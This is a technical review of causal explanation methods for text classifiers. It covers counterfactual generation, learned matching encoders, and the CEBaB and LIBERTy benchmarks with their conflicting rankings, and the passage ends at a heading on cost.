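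The theorem extends this to any two kinds of behaviour near an input, such as rising and falling, or reacting to a feature and ignoring it. No rule that uses only the weights can tell them apart better than guessing, if the rule is judged by its worst result over all the models in question. A positive weight doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a weight of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a study of clinical trials, which concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' measured survival.

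The theorem has conditions:

- The feature must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, or at least take more than a few values.
- The baseline must include inputs outside the range the user is asking about.
- The possible models must include sufficiently flexible ones, as neural networks of reasonable size do. For linear models, most attribution methods give the right answer.

The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which has a different problem because it describes the model only near the input. It also doesn't directly cover SHAP when each word is either present or hidden, because such a feature has only two values. The weights can still mislead in that case. In the "not good" example, "good" had a positive SHAP weight even though it lowered the review's score.

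A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on eight standard data sets of tables and images, and found that they can also fail on average. They advise defining the question precisely, then running the model many times on inputs chosen to answer it. An applicant who wants to know how a sixth year of experience would affect the score should change five to six and look at the result. For concepts in text, the equivalent is to get a version of the review in which the waiter is friendly.

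### Estimates from labelled texts

The easiest way to get such reviews is to use an existing collection. Abraham and colleagues tested three simple estimators that need only the outputs of the model being explained and labels for the concepts in each text. For example, a label records whether a review is positive or negative about the service, or doesn't mention it.

CONEXP, short for conditional expectation, subtracts one average from another:

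CONEXP(C, c → c′) = average of f(x) where C = c′ − average of f(x) where C = c

In an earlier example, this comparison wrongly credited service with 0.36 because good service and good food tended to occur together. It also gives the same answer for every review, since the formula doesn't include the review being explained.

The S-Learner fits a small statistical model, a logistic regression, that predicts the explained model's output from all the labels. To estimate how service affects the output for a review, the analyst enters the review's labels into the regression twice, once as they are and once with the service label changed, and subtracts one result from the other. In the earlier example, the score depended only on food and noise, so a good fit would give service no weight.

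But the S-Learner doesn't use the text of a review, only its labels. It gives the same estimate for a review that describes a slightly slow waiter and one that describes an abusive waiter, provided all their labels match. It can also miss interactions between concepts. Suppose a model adds 0.4 for good service, but only when the food is also good, and all four combinations of food and service are equally common. A formula that adds up a separate contribution for each concept will estimate the effect of service as 0.2 for every review, when the true effect is 0.4 for reviews with good food and zero for the rest.

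The third estimator, Approx, looks for a real review with the labels that the counterfactual review would have. For the lobster review with a friendly waiter, those labels are good food, good service, good ambiance and no mention of noise. Gat and colleagues give "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" as a match. If several reviews qualify, Approx picks one at random. The estimate is the model's output for the matching review minus its output for the original.

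Gat and colleagues point out that Approx holds all the other labelled concepts fixed, although Abraham and colleagues list it as having no control for confounders. It doesn't hold anything else fixed, such as the dish, the length or the writer's style. Sometimes no review matches, because four concepts with three values each can combine in 81 ways and real reviews are not spread evenly across them. Gat and colleagues had about 730 candidate reviews, an average of nine per combination.

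All three estimators depend on accurate labels. Abraham and colleagues used classifiers to predict the labels that the S-Learner and Approx need for new texts. If a classifier misses a sarcastic remark about the food, the analyst will compare reviews that differ on food as well as service.

### Having a language model write the counterfactual

Instead of searching for a suitable review, an analyst can ask a language model to write one. Gat and colleagues do this in four steps:

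1. Use the causal graph to find the adjustment set, which is the set of concepts to hold fixed. For the effect of service, these are food, ambiance and noise.
2. Tell the generator to change the service from negative to positive and keep the adjustment set as it is. If the change could affect other concepts, the prompt can mention them.
3. Run the explained model on the original text x and the new text x̃.
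4. Subtract: f(x̃) − f(x).

The graph matters because an instruction that seems careful can hold the wrong variable fixed and spoil the comparison. Suppose the prompt also required the diner's overall rating to stay at four stars. A friendly waiter would normally raise it to five, so the generator would have to make something else worse, perhaps the lobster. The model's output would then reflect both changes. The overall rating is a collider, so it doesn't belong in the adjustment set.

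Mediators, such as the sore throat in the earlier medical example, belong in the adjustment set only if the analyst wants the direct effect.

Gat and colleagues tried ChatGPT with instructions alone and with three examples of human edits in the prompt. The examples helped, and twelve were enough to cover all four concepts. The team also trained T5, a much smaller model, on reviews paired with human edits. It did better still, but collecting those pairs is laborious.

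### Learning to find better matches

Generating a text for every explanation is slow and expensive, and a hospital may not be allowed to send patients' messages to an outside company. Gat and colleagues therefore developed a method that uses a language model only during preparation. Like Approx, the method then uses an existing text in place of a generated one, but it selects that text more carefully.

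The method uses an encoder, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers, φ(x). The similarity s of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they point the same way. The best match for a review x is the most similar candidate with the new value of the concept:

m(x) = argmax s(φ(x), φ(x′)), over all x′ with C = c′

An ordinary encoder is unsuitable because it may put two lobster reviews close together even if one praises the lobster and the other condemns it. To train a better one, Gat and colleagues assembled four sets of texts for each review. Their examples for the lobster review, when the change is to positive service, are:

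| Set | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | ChatGPT's edits of the right concept | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." |
| Matches | Real reviews that agree on the adjustment set | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." |
| Misspecified counterfactuals | ChatGPT's edits of a wrong concept | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." |
| Misspecified matches | Real reviews that differ on the adjustment set | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." |

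Training uses a contrastive loss, which is small when the review is more similar to the texts in a preferred set A than to those in another set B:

L(x, A, B) = −log [ Σ_A e^(s(x,a)/τ) / (Σ_A e^(s(x,a)/τ) + Σ_B e^(s(x,b)/τ)) ]

The constant τ, which Gat and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. With one text in each set, the loss is 0.13 when the preferred text has a similarity of 0.8 and the other has 0.6. It rises to 0.69 if the similarities are equal, and to 2.13 if the 0.8 and 0.6 are swapped.

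The encoder should rank counterfactuals first, then matches, then misspecified counterfactuals, then misspecified matches. This ranking requires six comparisons, one for each pair of sets. The least obvious one places matches above misspecified counterfactuals. The misspecified counterfactual "Excellent lobster and rude waiter" shares nearly all its words with the original review, but the waiter is still rude and the decor has disappeared. The pizza review, a match, shares hardly any words with the original but is the better stand-in. Training on such pairs stops the encoder from choosing texts just for their similar wording.

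Gat and colleagues left each set out of the training in turn to see which ones matter. When the candidates were ordinary reviews, leaving out a set made no significant difference. The full training helped only when they added unusual candidates, namely edited reviews. Encoders trained without matches or without misspecified counterfactuals then often chose a wrongly edited review over a valid match.

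The encoder never uses the explained model's outputs. Gat and colleagues even decided when to stop training without checking how accurate the explanations were, because that would have meant using the explained model. Each encoder handles only one concept but works for any number of models.

### Why averaging several stand-ins helps

A single stand-in can be unrepresentative, so Gat and colleagues also average over the best K:

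estimate = (1/K) Σ [f(x̃ᵢ) − f(x)]

If the errors are independent and equally large, averaging divides their typical size by √K. With ten stand-ins, a typical error of 0.20 falls to about 0.06. But ten edits by the same generator probably share some of its habits. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

where σ is the typical size of a single error. With a correlation of 0.5, ten edits reduce a typical error of 0.20 only to about 0.15, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 0.14.

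Averaging over more matches also means including worse ones. When Gat and colleagues explained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, their method's error fell until the number of matches, K, reached about 20, and then rose. At 100 matches, the error was as large as with one. They used ten matches throughout, a choice they call arbitrary. Averaging improved every method they tested, including the generators.

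Averaging over matches can't correct for a feature of the original review that the matches lack. Suppose a model deducts 0.10 from long reviews, and a long review with a rude waiter scores 0.30. With a friendly waiter, it would score 0.60. If ten short matches with friendly waiters score 0.70 on average, the estimated effect is 0.40 instead of 0.30. Adding more short reviews wouldn't fix this, but using matches of similar length would. Gat and colleagues include generated counterfactuals in training partly because these normally keep the original's length and style.

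Over a large collection of texts, such differences should cancel out, because length is unrelated to the service in the assumed graph. They matter most for small collections and for explanations of single decisions.

### What an analyst still has to supply

These methods don't require access to the model's internals, but the analyst must supply several things, starting with a causal graph. If an expert overlooks that noise affects reviews, nobody will instruct the generator to hold noise fixed. Gat and colleagues reply that no method can estimate causal effects accurately without such a graph, and that the effort is worthwhile in fields like medicine. They also expect the work to become more automatic.

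Matching also needs concept labels, and automation already helps with these. Gat and colleagues got similar results when ChatGPT labelled the concepts instead of people. Good candidates are harder to find. When the researchers added the human-edited counterfactuals to the candidates, the learned encoder found matches good enough to outperform the generators. The encoder could evidently recognise a good match, but ordinary collections rarely contain one. A rejected applicant with an unusual career may have no counterpart, and a search will still return the nearest candidate.

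Generation avoids this difficulty but depends on the quality of the edits. A 2024 EMNLP study found that language models struggle to keep their edits minimal. Gat and colleagues had to use classifiers to filter out ChatGPT edits that also changed another concept. Without this filter, their encoder learned to rank wrongly edited reviews above valid matches.

The problem can be subtle, as one of their own examples shows. They asked GPT-4 to change the job of a tweet's author, a teenage girl, to farmer. In the new tweet, "OMG" became "Gosh", "stepmom" became "ma", and the incident took place in the fields. The fields suggest a farmer, but "Gosh" and "ma" could also make the writer sound older. If a model's output changed in response to the new tweet, the cause might be her apparent age or a stereotype of how farmers talk.

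However, the smallest edit is not always the right one. If gender has influenced an applicant's education, changing only the name on the CV does not capture the total effect of gender, which includes its effect through education. Checking which concepts changed is therefore more useful than counting the changed words.

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, build such a check into the generation. They accept an edit only if the intended concept changed in the right direction and no more than one or two others changed. If an edit fails, they tell the model why and let it try again, up to five times, before setting that concept aside for the moment.

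The tolerance is generous. For one of their models, the medical texts had only four concepts, so an edit could pass even if it changed two of the three concepts that should have stayed the same. That may be acceptable for collecting varied texts, but it would be too loose for explaining a single diagnosis. The same model also writes and checks the edits, so it could make the same mistake in both steps.

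### Counterfactual chains and a graph of the model's own inference

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues instead use these edits to build a graph that is itself the explanation. In the restaurant graph, which an expert draws, the arrows lead from concepts to the text and from the text to the prediction. The researchers infer their graph's arrows from data, and these lead from the text to the concepts as the model detects them, and from those concepts to the prediction.

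The explained model performs most of the steps itself. It first classifies each text and proposes concepts that distinguish the classes. It then labels each concept in each text with the classes it supports. If the classes are migraine, sinusitis and influenza, for example, a headache might support the first two. Each concept can therefore have eight values, one for each possible subset of the three diseases, including none.

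Five such concepts have 32,768 possible combinations, and the medical data set had only 1,448 texts. To fill some of the gaps, the researchers build chains of counterfactuals. In one example, the model has to edit "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" so that sensitivity to light points less towards migraine, and it could produce "I feel a strong headache since this morning." If the new text passes the check, the researchers add it to the data and use it as the starting point for the next edit. Each chain has eleven rounds with one attempted edit per concept, so a text with five concepts can produce up to 55 new ones.

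An existing algorithm then infers the arrows from associations in the enlarged data. It allows concepts to influence each other in cycles. The researchers specify in advance that the prediction can't influence anything else, and that the text affects the prediction only through the concepts.

They applied the method to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For the medical texts, the three models proposed similar symptoms, but their graphs differed. For film reviews, the concepts also differed. Gemini's included sincerity and focus, while Qwen's included audience appeal and the quality of the performances.

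Nobody knows the true graph, so the researchers tested their graphs indirectly. If a graph is right, the concepts with an arrow directly into the prediction should predict it better than sets that lack some of them. The table shows how often a simple statistical model got the prediction right from each set of concepts.

| Explained model | Diagnosis, concepts from the graph | Diagnosis, other sets | Film reviews, concepts from the graph | Film reviews, other sets |
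|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The concepts from the graph did better every time, but they beat the average of the other sets by only 3 to 8 points. A procedure that simply picked the best predictors would also pass this test, so passing it is weak evidence that the arrows are causal. The statistical model also got about a third of the diagnoses wrong. Either it was too simple, or the explained models used something that the concepts don't capture.

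A list of concepts can miss something that influences a model, as a third task shows. The models chose the better of two answers to a question, and swapping the order of the answers changed their choice in more than 30 per cent of cases. The researchers presented every pair in both orders to balance the data, but a graph of concepts such as clarity and relevance still won't show a user how much the order matters.

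A deeper doubt is that the labels come from asking the model which diagnosis a symptom supports, which is close to asking it to explain itself. The tests of self-explanations showed that the reasons a model gives can differ from what changes its answers. The graph might therefore describe how the model talks about symptoms rather than how it diagnoses patients. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that such self-assessments may be unfaithful and suggest checks by people or other models.

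The chains could also be used to check the graph more directly. If the graph has an arrow from fever to the diagnosis, edits that change only the fever should alter the diagnosis more often than edits that change only a symptom with no path to the diagnosis. The researchers already have the texts and outputs for this test, and would only need someone else to confirm what each edit changed.

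## How close do the methods come to the true effects?

Scoring an explanation method requires knowing the true effect, which for text means knowing the missing counterfactual. CEBaB (2022) uses people's edits of real restaurant reviews as a substitute. LIBERTy (January 2026) uses texts from an artificial world, where the counterfactuals are exact. The methods that score best differ between the two benchmarks.

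### How CEBaB measures error

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. They paid crowdworkers to edit the reviews so that one concept (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned and everything else stayed the same. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave it a rating from one to five stars. In 99 per cent of the edits, most labellers agreed that the concept had the intended value. Workers agreed less on the ratings, and 12 per cent of the texts had no majority rating.

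To test a method, Abraham and colleagues run the explained model on a review x and its human edit x̃. The difference between the two outputs counts as the true effect. The explanation method has to estimate it without seeing the edit, and its error is the average distance between estimate and effect over all pairs D:

error = (1/|D|) Σ Dist(f(x̃) − f(x), estimate)

Both the effect and the estimate are lists of five numbers, one per star rating. Abraham and colleagues measure the distance between them in three ways:

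- The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so it reflects errors in both direction and size.
- The cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the lists. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.
- The norm difference compares only the lengths of the lists and ignores their direction.

In the earlier table for the lobster review, changing the waiter from rude to friendly had an effect of (−0.04, −0.08, −0.18, −0.10, +0.40), which has a length of 0.46. Three possible estimates would score as follows:

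| Estimate | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true effect | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| The true effect with every sign reversed | 0.92 | 2 | 0 | 0.97 |
| No effect at all | 0.46 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

The cosine distance is undefined for an estimate of zero and counts as 1 in the table. Later studies report the average of the three distances, which is convenient but can hide what kind of mistake a method makes.

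### Most methods lost to a simple baseline

Abraham and colleagues intended Approx, which matches reviews by their concept labels, as a baseline for the other methods. The table shows the errors for BERT, with the average of the three distances added. "Random guess" is the difference between two random sets of probabilities.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
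| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

TCAV did no better on average than a random guess, and ConceptSHAP did worse. Only the S-Learner was competitive with Approx. It had a lower L2 distance than Approx for all four models that Abraham and colleagues explained, and for GPT-2 it matched or beat Approx on every measure.

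The comparison was somewhat unfair to the methods that work on a model's internal representations. Approx and the S-Learner are told whether service is changing from negative to positive or the reverse, and they use predicted labels for all four concepts. TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM get neither. CausaLM and INLP can only remove a concept, so they can't properly estimate the effect of making service friendly. The scores of these methods show how poorly they suit the task, but don't necessarily show that they describe the model wrongly.

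Approx beat the other methods, but the results for the recurrent network suggest that it still wasn't accurate. On that network, CausaLM's L2 distance and norm difference were both 0.76, and its cosine distance was 1.00. A method that always reported no effect would get this pattern. If CausaLM did that, 0.76 is the average length of the true effects, and Approx's estimates for single reviews, with an L2 distance of 0.86, were worse than always reporting no effect. The S-Learner's, at 0.73, were only slightly better.

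Approx probably loses accuracy because it relies on one random review, which differs from the original in accidental ways. The S-Learner averages out these differences because it predicts from the labels alone.

### Better scores from counterfactual texts

Wu and colleagues trained causal proxy models on CEBaB's edited reviews, which the methods in the table did not use for training, and got much lower errors. For BERT, the version with markers had an L2 distance of 0.45, a cosine distance of 0.35 and a norm difference of 0.24, which average 0.35. When they trained it on pairs of existing reviews with matching labels instead, the average was 0.49, still lower than that of every method in the table.

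When Wu and colleagues gave the S-Learner the same human edits, its L2 distance for BERT only fell from 0.74 to 0.73, so the extra texts alone don't explain the proxy's improvement. The proxy gained much more because its training directly rewards it for predicting how the explained model responds to an edit.

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write the counterfactuals, with examples of human edits in the prompt. This method needed no training and was nearly as accurate as the proxies. For the recurrent network, it did better than the proxy that overwrites a block of numbers, with an L2 distance of 0.49 compared with 0.54. But if the average effect for that network really was 0.76, GPT-3's typical error was about two thirds the size of the effect it was estimating.

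Gat and colleagues confirmed that generated counterfactuals do well on CEBaB. They explained five models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and tested 24 changes, six for each concept. The table shows their average errors with one text per estimate and with ten.

| Source of the stand-in text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
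| ChatGPT with instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Match by the causally trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Match by concept labels (Approx) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Match by an ordinary sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Match by an encoder trained to predict star ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the new value of the concept | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Every generator did better with one text than any matching method did with ten. Among the matching methods, the causally trained encoder was consistently better by a modest margin. Its error dropped to 0.09 when the candidates included the human edits.

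With one match, the encoder trained to predict star ratings did no better than picking at random. It was especially poor at the direction of effects, with cosine distances between 0.63 and 0.84. This is probably because such an encoder places reviews with similar ratings close together. When it is used to match a four-star review with one that has good service, it tends to find another four-star review. The explained model then gives both reviews similar ratings, and the effect of service disappears. This resembles the mistake of holding the star rating fixed.

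### A second test with tweets

CEBaB covers one simple task, so Gat and colleagues built another benchmark from tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton. The models being explained predict whether the writer supports, opposes or is neutral towards the tweet's topic. The concepts to change are the writer's age, gender and job.

GPT-4 rewrote 70 per cent of the tweets to suggest a particular kind of writer, such as a teenage girl or an elderly professor. It also wrote the reference counterfactuals for the 500 test tweets. Gat and colleagues made the writer's characteristics correlate with the original labels so that a model could learn to rely on them. They then made matching harder by allowing only candidates about a different subject, so the match for a tweet about feminism might be one about climate change.

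With one text per estimate, ChatGPT's counterfactuals had an average error of 0.41. The causally trained encoder had 0.62 and a random match 0.70. With ten texts, the figures were 0.38, 0.57 and 0.63. (These are averages of the published distances for the two explained models.)

Generation performed best again, though its estimates were worse than the averages suggest. For the model trained on labels from GPT-4, generation with one text had an L2 distance of only 0.22 but a cosine distance of 0.74. Because the writer's characteristics had little effect on that model, the L2 distance stayed small even when the estimates pointed in the wrong direction. As Gat and colleagues acknowledge, this test may favour generation because the references also came from a language model.

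### How LIBERTy gets exact counterfactuals

Toker and colleagues wanted references that didn't depend on anyone's editing, so they wrote equations that determine the value of each concept and used GPT-4o to turn the values into text. The three data sets are interviews in which nurses describe their work, forum posts in which patients describe symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. The models being explained predict workplace violence, a disease and the applicant's quality, respectively.

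In the nurses' data set, for example, the equation for the department is

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + chance)

with the result kept between 0 and 3. Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and each racial group has a number from 0 to 3. Department 1 is intensive care and department 2 is psychiatry. One of the generated nurses is James, an African American man (race 0) who works in psychiatry. Suppose the chance term for him is 0.7. The sum is then 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.6, which rounds to 2. If James had been a woman, the sum would have been 1.1, which rounds to 1. The counterfactual James is therefore a woman who works in intensive care, and GPT-4o writes her interview from the new values.

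Two further inputs keep the texts varied but comparable. A template, such as a particular sequence of interview questions, sets the structure, and a persona supplies personal details. Both stay the same in the counterfactual. GPT-4o generates both texts with its randomness switched off. Otherwise, the second might be a completely different story, and it would be unclear how much of the difference was due to gender.

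The equations are only loosely based on reality and shouldn't be used to learn about nursing. Their realism matters less than whether the texts express the right concept values, because the benchmark tests whether a method can find a concept's effect on a model, whatever the model has learned. Thirteen annotators found 94.2 per cent of the concept values in the texts they checked, but only 84.7 per cent in the job applications. They rated how well pairs of texts worked as an original and its counterfactual at 4.44 out of 5 on average.

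The error measure is the same average of three distances as before. Toker and colleagues also turned order-faithfulness into a score for single texts. They take two changes, subtract one true effect from the other, do the same with the two estimates, and count how often the signs agree. With invented figures for one applicant:

| | Weak | Qualified | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of a better degree | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
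| True effect of a certificate | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| True difference | −0.20 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Estimated difference | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.05 |

The signs agree for the first two labels but not for "outstanding", so the score is two thirds. A perfect method would score 1.

### The ranking on LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues explained the predictions of five models. Three were small models trained on the artificial texts (DeBERTa, T5 and a version of Qwen 2.5), and two were used without such training (Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o). The table shows averages over the five models and three data sets.

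| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Match by an encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match by predicted probabilities of the concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Match by concept labels (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match by an ordinary sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match by DeBERTa without further training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals generated by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
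| LEACE (diagnosis only, three models) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE came last, but its figures come from one data set, so it is fairer to compare the methods on that data set alone. LEACE still comes last there. For the same three models and the same diagnoses, generation had an average error of 0.59 and the best matching method had an average error of 0.29.

Generation had gone from first place to last among the methods tested on all three data sets. Its error was highest on diagnosis, at 0.67. But when Toker and colleagues explained GPT-4o's judgements of job applicants, generation had the lowest error, at 0.43. The best matching method still ordered the effects correctly slightly more often.

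The winning method's low error may be partly due to its encoder, which, like one of the explained models, is a version of DeBERTa trained to predict the label. Its error was only 0.16 when explaining that model, compared with 0.48 when explaining GPT-4o. But without DeBERTa among the explained models, its average error would still have been about 0.39, compared with 0.46 for matching by concept probabilities and 0.56 for generation.

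### Why did the ranking reverse?

Toker and colleagues think CEBaB measures how well a method imitates human editing. A crowdworker asked to make the waiter in a restaurant review friendly changes a few words, and so does ChatGPT, so their edits resemble each other whether or not the diner would have written anything like them. In LIBERTy, the reference comes from the equations, so resembling a human edit doesn't improve a method's score.

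Some of the CEBaB results fit this explanation. The best generator was T5, a small model trained to reproduce the human edits, which beat the far larger ChatGPT. Wu and colleagues also tried GPT-3 with two kinds of example in the prompt. Its L2 distance for the recurrent network was 0.76 with matching reviews and 0.49 with human edits. But we'd also expect both results if human edits are simply good counterfactuals, because a generator should then learn from them.

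The two benchmarks also differ in many other ways, and the tweets help separate some of these differences. In the table, "generation" means a model given instructions but no examples.

| | CEBaB | Tweets | LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Short, by diners | Short, mostly by GPT-4 | Over 300 words on average, by GPT-4o |
| Reference | Human edit | GPT-4 edit | Text from the equations |
| Matches per estimate | 1 | 1 | 3 |
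| Error of generation | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Error of Approx | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Synthetic text can't be the whole explanation, because most of the tweets were synthetic and generation still performed best. The tweet test used an edit as its reference, which the imitation account requires. But the test is weak evidence because the matching methods had to use tweets about other subjects.

Text length is harder to rule out as an explanation. Generation won on both collections of short texts and lost on the long ones. In his interview, James gives his age as 43 and later describes turning 40 as a milestone. An editor who changes his age to 30 has to change both passages, and if the editor misses one, a model might react to it. Toker and colleagues themselves suggest that short, simple texts make generation look good.

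Which model wrote the texts may have mattered too. In LIBERTy, GPT-4o wrote the original texts, the references and the candidates for matching, while Gemini wrote the edits. Matches therefore share the references' style, which edits may lack. Three of the explained models had also been trained only on GPT-4o's texts, so they might react to Gemini's wording as well as to the changed concept. This can't be the full explanation either, because generation also did badly on diagnosis for Llama and GPT-4o, which had no such training.

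The generator, Gemini, also lacked the equations used to produce the test texts. Its instructions listed the concepts that a nurse's gender might influence, but it could not work out from them that James would have been in intensive care as a woman. The candidates for matching came from the same equations as the test texts, so they reflected the usual connections between gender and department.

Approx, however, doesn't use those connections. It looks for a woman who matches James on all the other concepts, or all but one, so the woman it finds will usually be in psychiatry too. It misses the same indirect effects that a careful editor would miss, yet its error was 0.45, compared with 0.55 for generation. Not having the equations is therefore unlikely to be the main reason generation had the larger error.

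Some smaller choices also favoured matching. Each match-based estimate averaged three texts, and Toker and colleagues describe no similar averaging for generation. On CEBaB, however, even going from one text to ten improved Approx by only 0.09. Toker and colleagues also say they used the generation prompt that did best in a preliminary test, but it ranked third out of four in their published results, with an error of 0.57. The best prompt had an error of 0.54, so using it would have narrowed the gap only slightly.

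The imitation account also doesn't explain a second reversal. On CEBaB, an encoder trained to predict the label did no better than random choice with one match, but the same approach ranked first on LIBERTy. Neither method generates text, so editing skill can't explain the reversal. Toker and colleagues suggest that this training teaches the encoder which texts are similar in ways that matter for the task. That explanation is reasonable, but it should also have applied to CEBaB's restaurant reviews.

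An experiment could test the imitation account. People could edit LIBERTy's texts as they did the restaurant reviews, and researchers could score those edits as an explanation method. The problem would be editing itself if the human edits also scored worse than matching, and Gemini or its prompt if they scored better. A simpler check would take CEBaB's 176 pairs of differing edits and treat one edit in each pair as the reference and the other as the estimate, which would show how large an error a human editor makes. If that error were close to ChatGPT's 0.30, researchers couldn't use CEBaB to tell whether another generator was better than ChatGPT.

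Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart co-wrote both the study in which generation won and the one in which it lost, and Reichart also co-wrote CEBaB. Researchers have little reason to overturn their own result, which makes the reversal more believable. But the reversal doesn't rule out errors from assumptions that the studies share, so a repetition by an unconnected group would add more than another test by the same one. Wu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3 is partly such a repetition for the CEBaB result. None of them worked on Gat and colleagues' study, although most of them helped to create CEBaB.

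LIBERTy's ranking also applies only to total effects, because its references include everything that follows from a change. An auditor might instead want to know whether a model would treat James differently if he were a woman in the same psychiatric department. The correct edit would then change James's gender and keep the department the same, but LIBERTy would score that edit as an error.

### What an order-faithfulness of 0.49 means

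Generation's average score of 0.49 is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing the signs of the differences at random, but its individual results varied widely. It scored 0.71 for workplace violence when the explained model was DeBERTa, and 0.10 for diagnosis when the explained model was Llama.

Random errors would hardly ever produce a score as low as 0.10. Either the estimates were systematically in the wrong order, or many of them were tied and ties counted as disagreement. The published definition doesn't specify how to count ties. Without Llama, generation's average rises only to about 0.54.

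The theorem of Gat and colleagues guarantees order-faithfulness if the errors of the approximate counterfactuals average zero. A low score on single texts doesn't by itself refute that assumption. Suppose two changes have true effects of 0.20 and 0.15 on a probability, and each estimate is off by 0.30 in a random direction. The estimates for a single text will often be in the wrong order, but their averages over thousands of texts will nearly always be in the right order.

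Toker and colleagues also ran a better test, which averages the effects first and then ranks the concepts. The score is the share of concept pairs that a method puts in the right order. Matching with the label-trained encoder scored between 0.78 and 0.88 on the three data sets. Generation scored 0.77 for workplace violence, 0.60 for job applications and 0.48 for diagnosis. ConceptSHAP, which Toker and colleagues tested only this way, scored below 0.5 on all three.

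Two results show that averaging cancels some errors but not others. In explaining GPT-4o's predictions of workplace violence, generation scored only 0.57 on single texts, but after averaging it put 20 of the 21 pairs of concepts in the right order. For T5's diagnoses, it scored 0.48 on single texts and got only 7 of the 21 pairs right after averaging.

The diagnosis test had 932 pairs of texts for seven symptoms, or about 130 per symptom. Averaging over that many would shrink a random error of 0.5 on each text to about 0.04. Random error could still swap two symptoms with nearly equal effects, but it is unlikely to explain why two thirds of the order was wrong. The estimates were probably consistently too high for some symptoms and too low for others. When explaining DeBERTa, for example, generation ranked general weakness as the most important symptom, although it wasn't among the true top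 three.

The ranking is a rough check because it is based on 21 or 28 pairs of concepts per model and uses only the size of effects, not their sign. It still shows that we can't assume errors average to zero. Without exact counterfactuals, an analyst explaining a new model wouldn't know whether it was more like GPT-4o or T5 in this respect.

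## What does it cost to explain a model?

No method in the previous section did best on every benchmark, so a careful analyst might want to run several. Whether that is practical depends on the resources they need, which may include computing, human labels, expert time or access to the model. A method that needs less of one often needs more of another. Some work, such as drawing the causal graph, is needed only once per task, while other work must be repeated for every model or text explained.

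### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor wants to explain five models that rate restaurant reviews, using 1,000 reviews and the concepts of food, service, ambiance and noise. Each concept can be positive, negative or unmentioned, so each review has eight possible changes, two for each concept.

If a language model writes ten counterfactuals for each change, the audit takes 1,000 × 8 × 10 = 80,000 calls to that model. The five models being explained can all use the same texts, but each must rate the 80,000 new reviews and the 1,000 originals, for a total of 405,000 predictions.

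Matching needs far fewer predictions. With about 730 candidates, as in the experiments of Gat and colleagues, each model rates 1,730 reviews, for a total of 8,650. The auditor also has to train four encoders, one per concept.

CausaLM would take 20 retrained models, one for each concept in each explained model, while five causal proxy models would be enough.

| Method | Once for the task | For each explained model | For each new review |
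|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Causal graph | Nothing to train | 80 generated texts, 81 predictions per model |
| Matching | Causal graph, concept labels, four encoders | 730 predictions | One prediction per model and a search |
| CausaLM | Causal graph, concept labels | Four retrained models | One prediction by the model, four by its counterparts |
| Causal proxy model | Training pairs | One trained proxy | One prediction by the model, eight by its proxy |

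Generation is therefore convenient for comparing many models on a fixed set of texts, and matching for explaining a constant stream of new texts.

Training the encoders can offset much of what matching saves. Gat and colleagues had ChatGPT write up to ten counterfactuals at a time for their training reviews, which also numbered about 730. Writing one counterfactual for each possible change to each review would take 5,840 texts, and writing ten would take 58,400. Direct generation uses 80 texts per review, so matching would need fewer generated texts only after the auditor had explained between 73 and 730 reviews. The auditor could also train the encoders without generated texts, which hardly changed the error when the candidates were ordinary reviews.

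### Is matching a thousand times faster?

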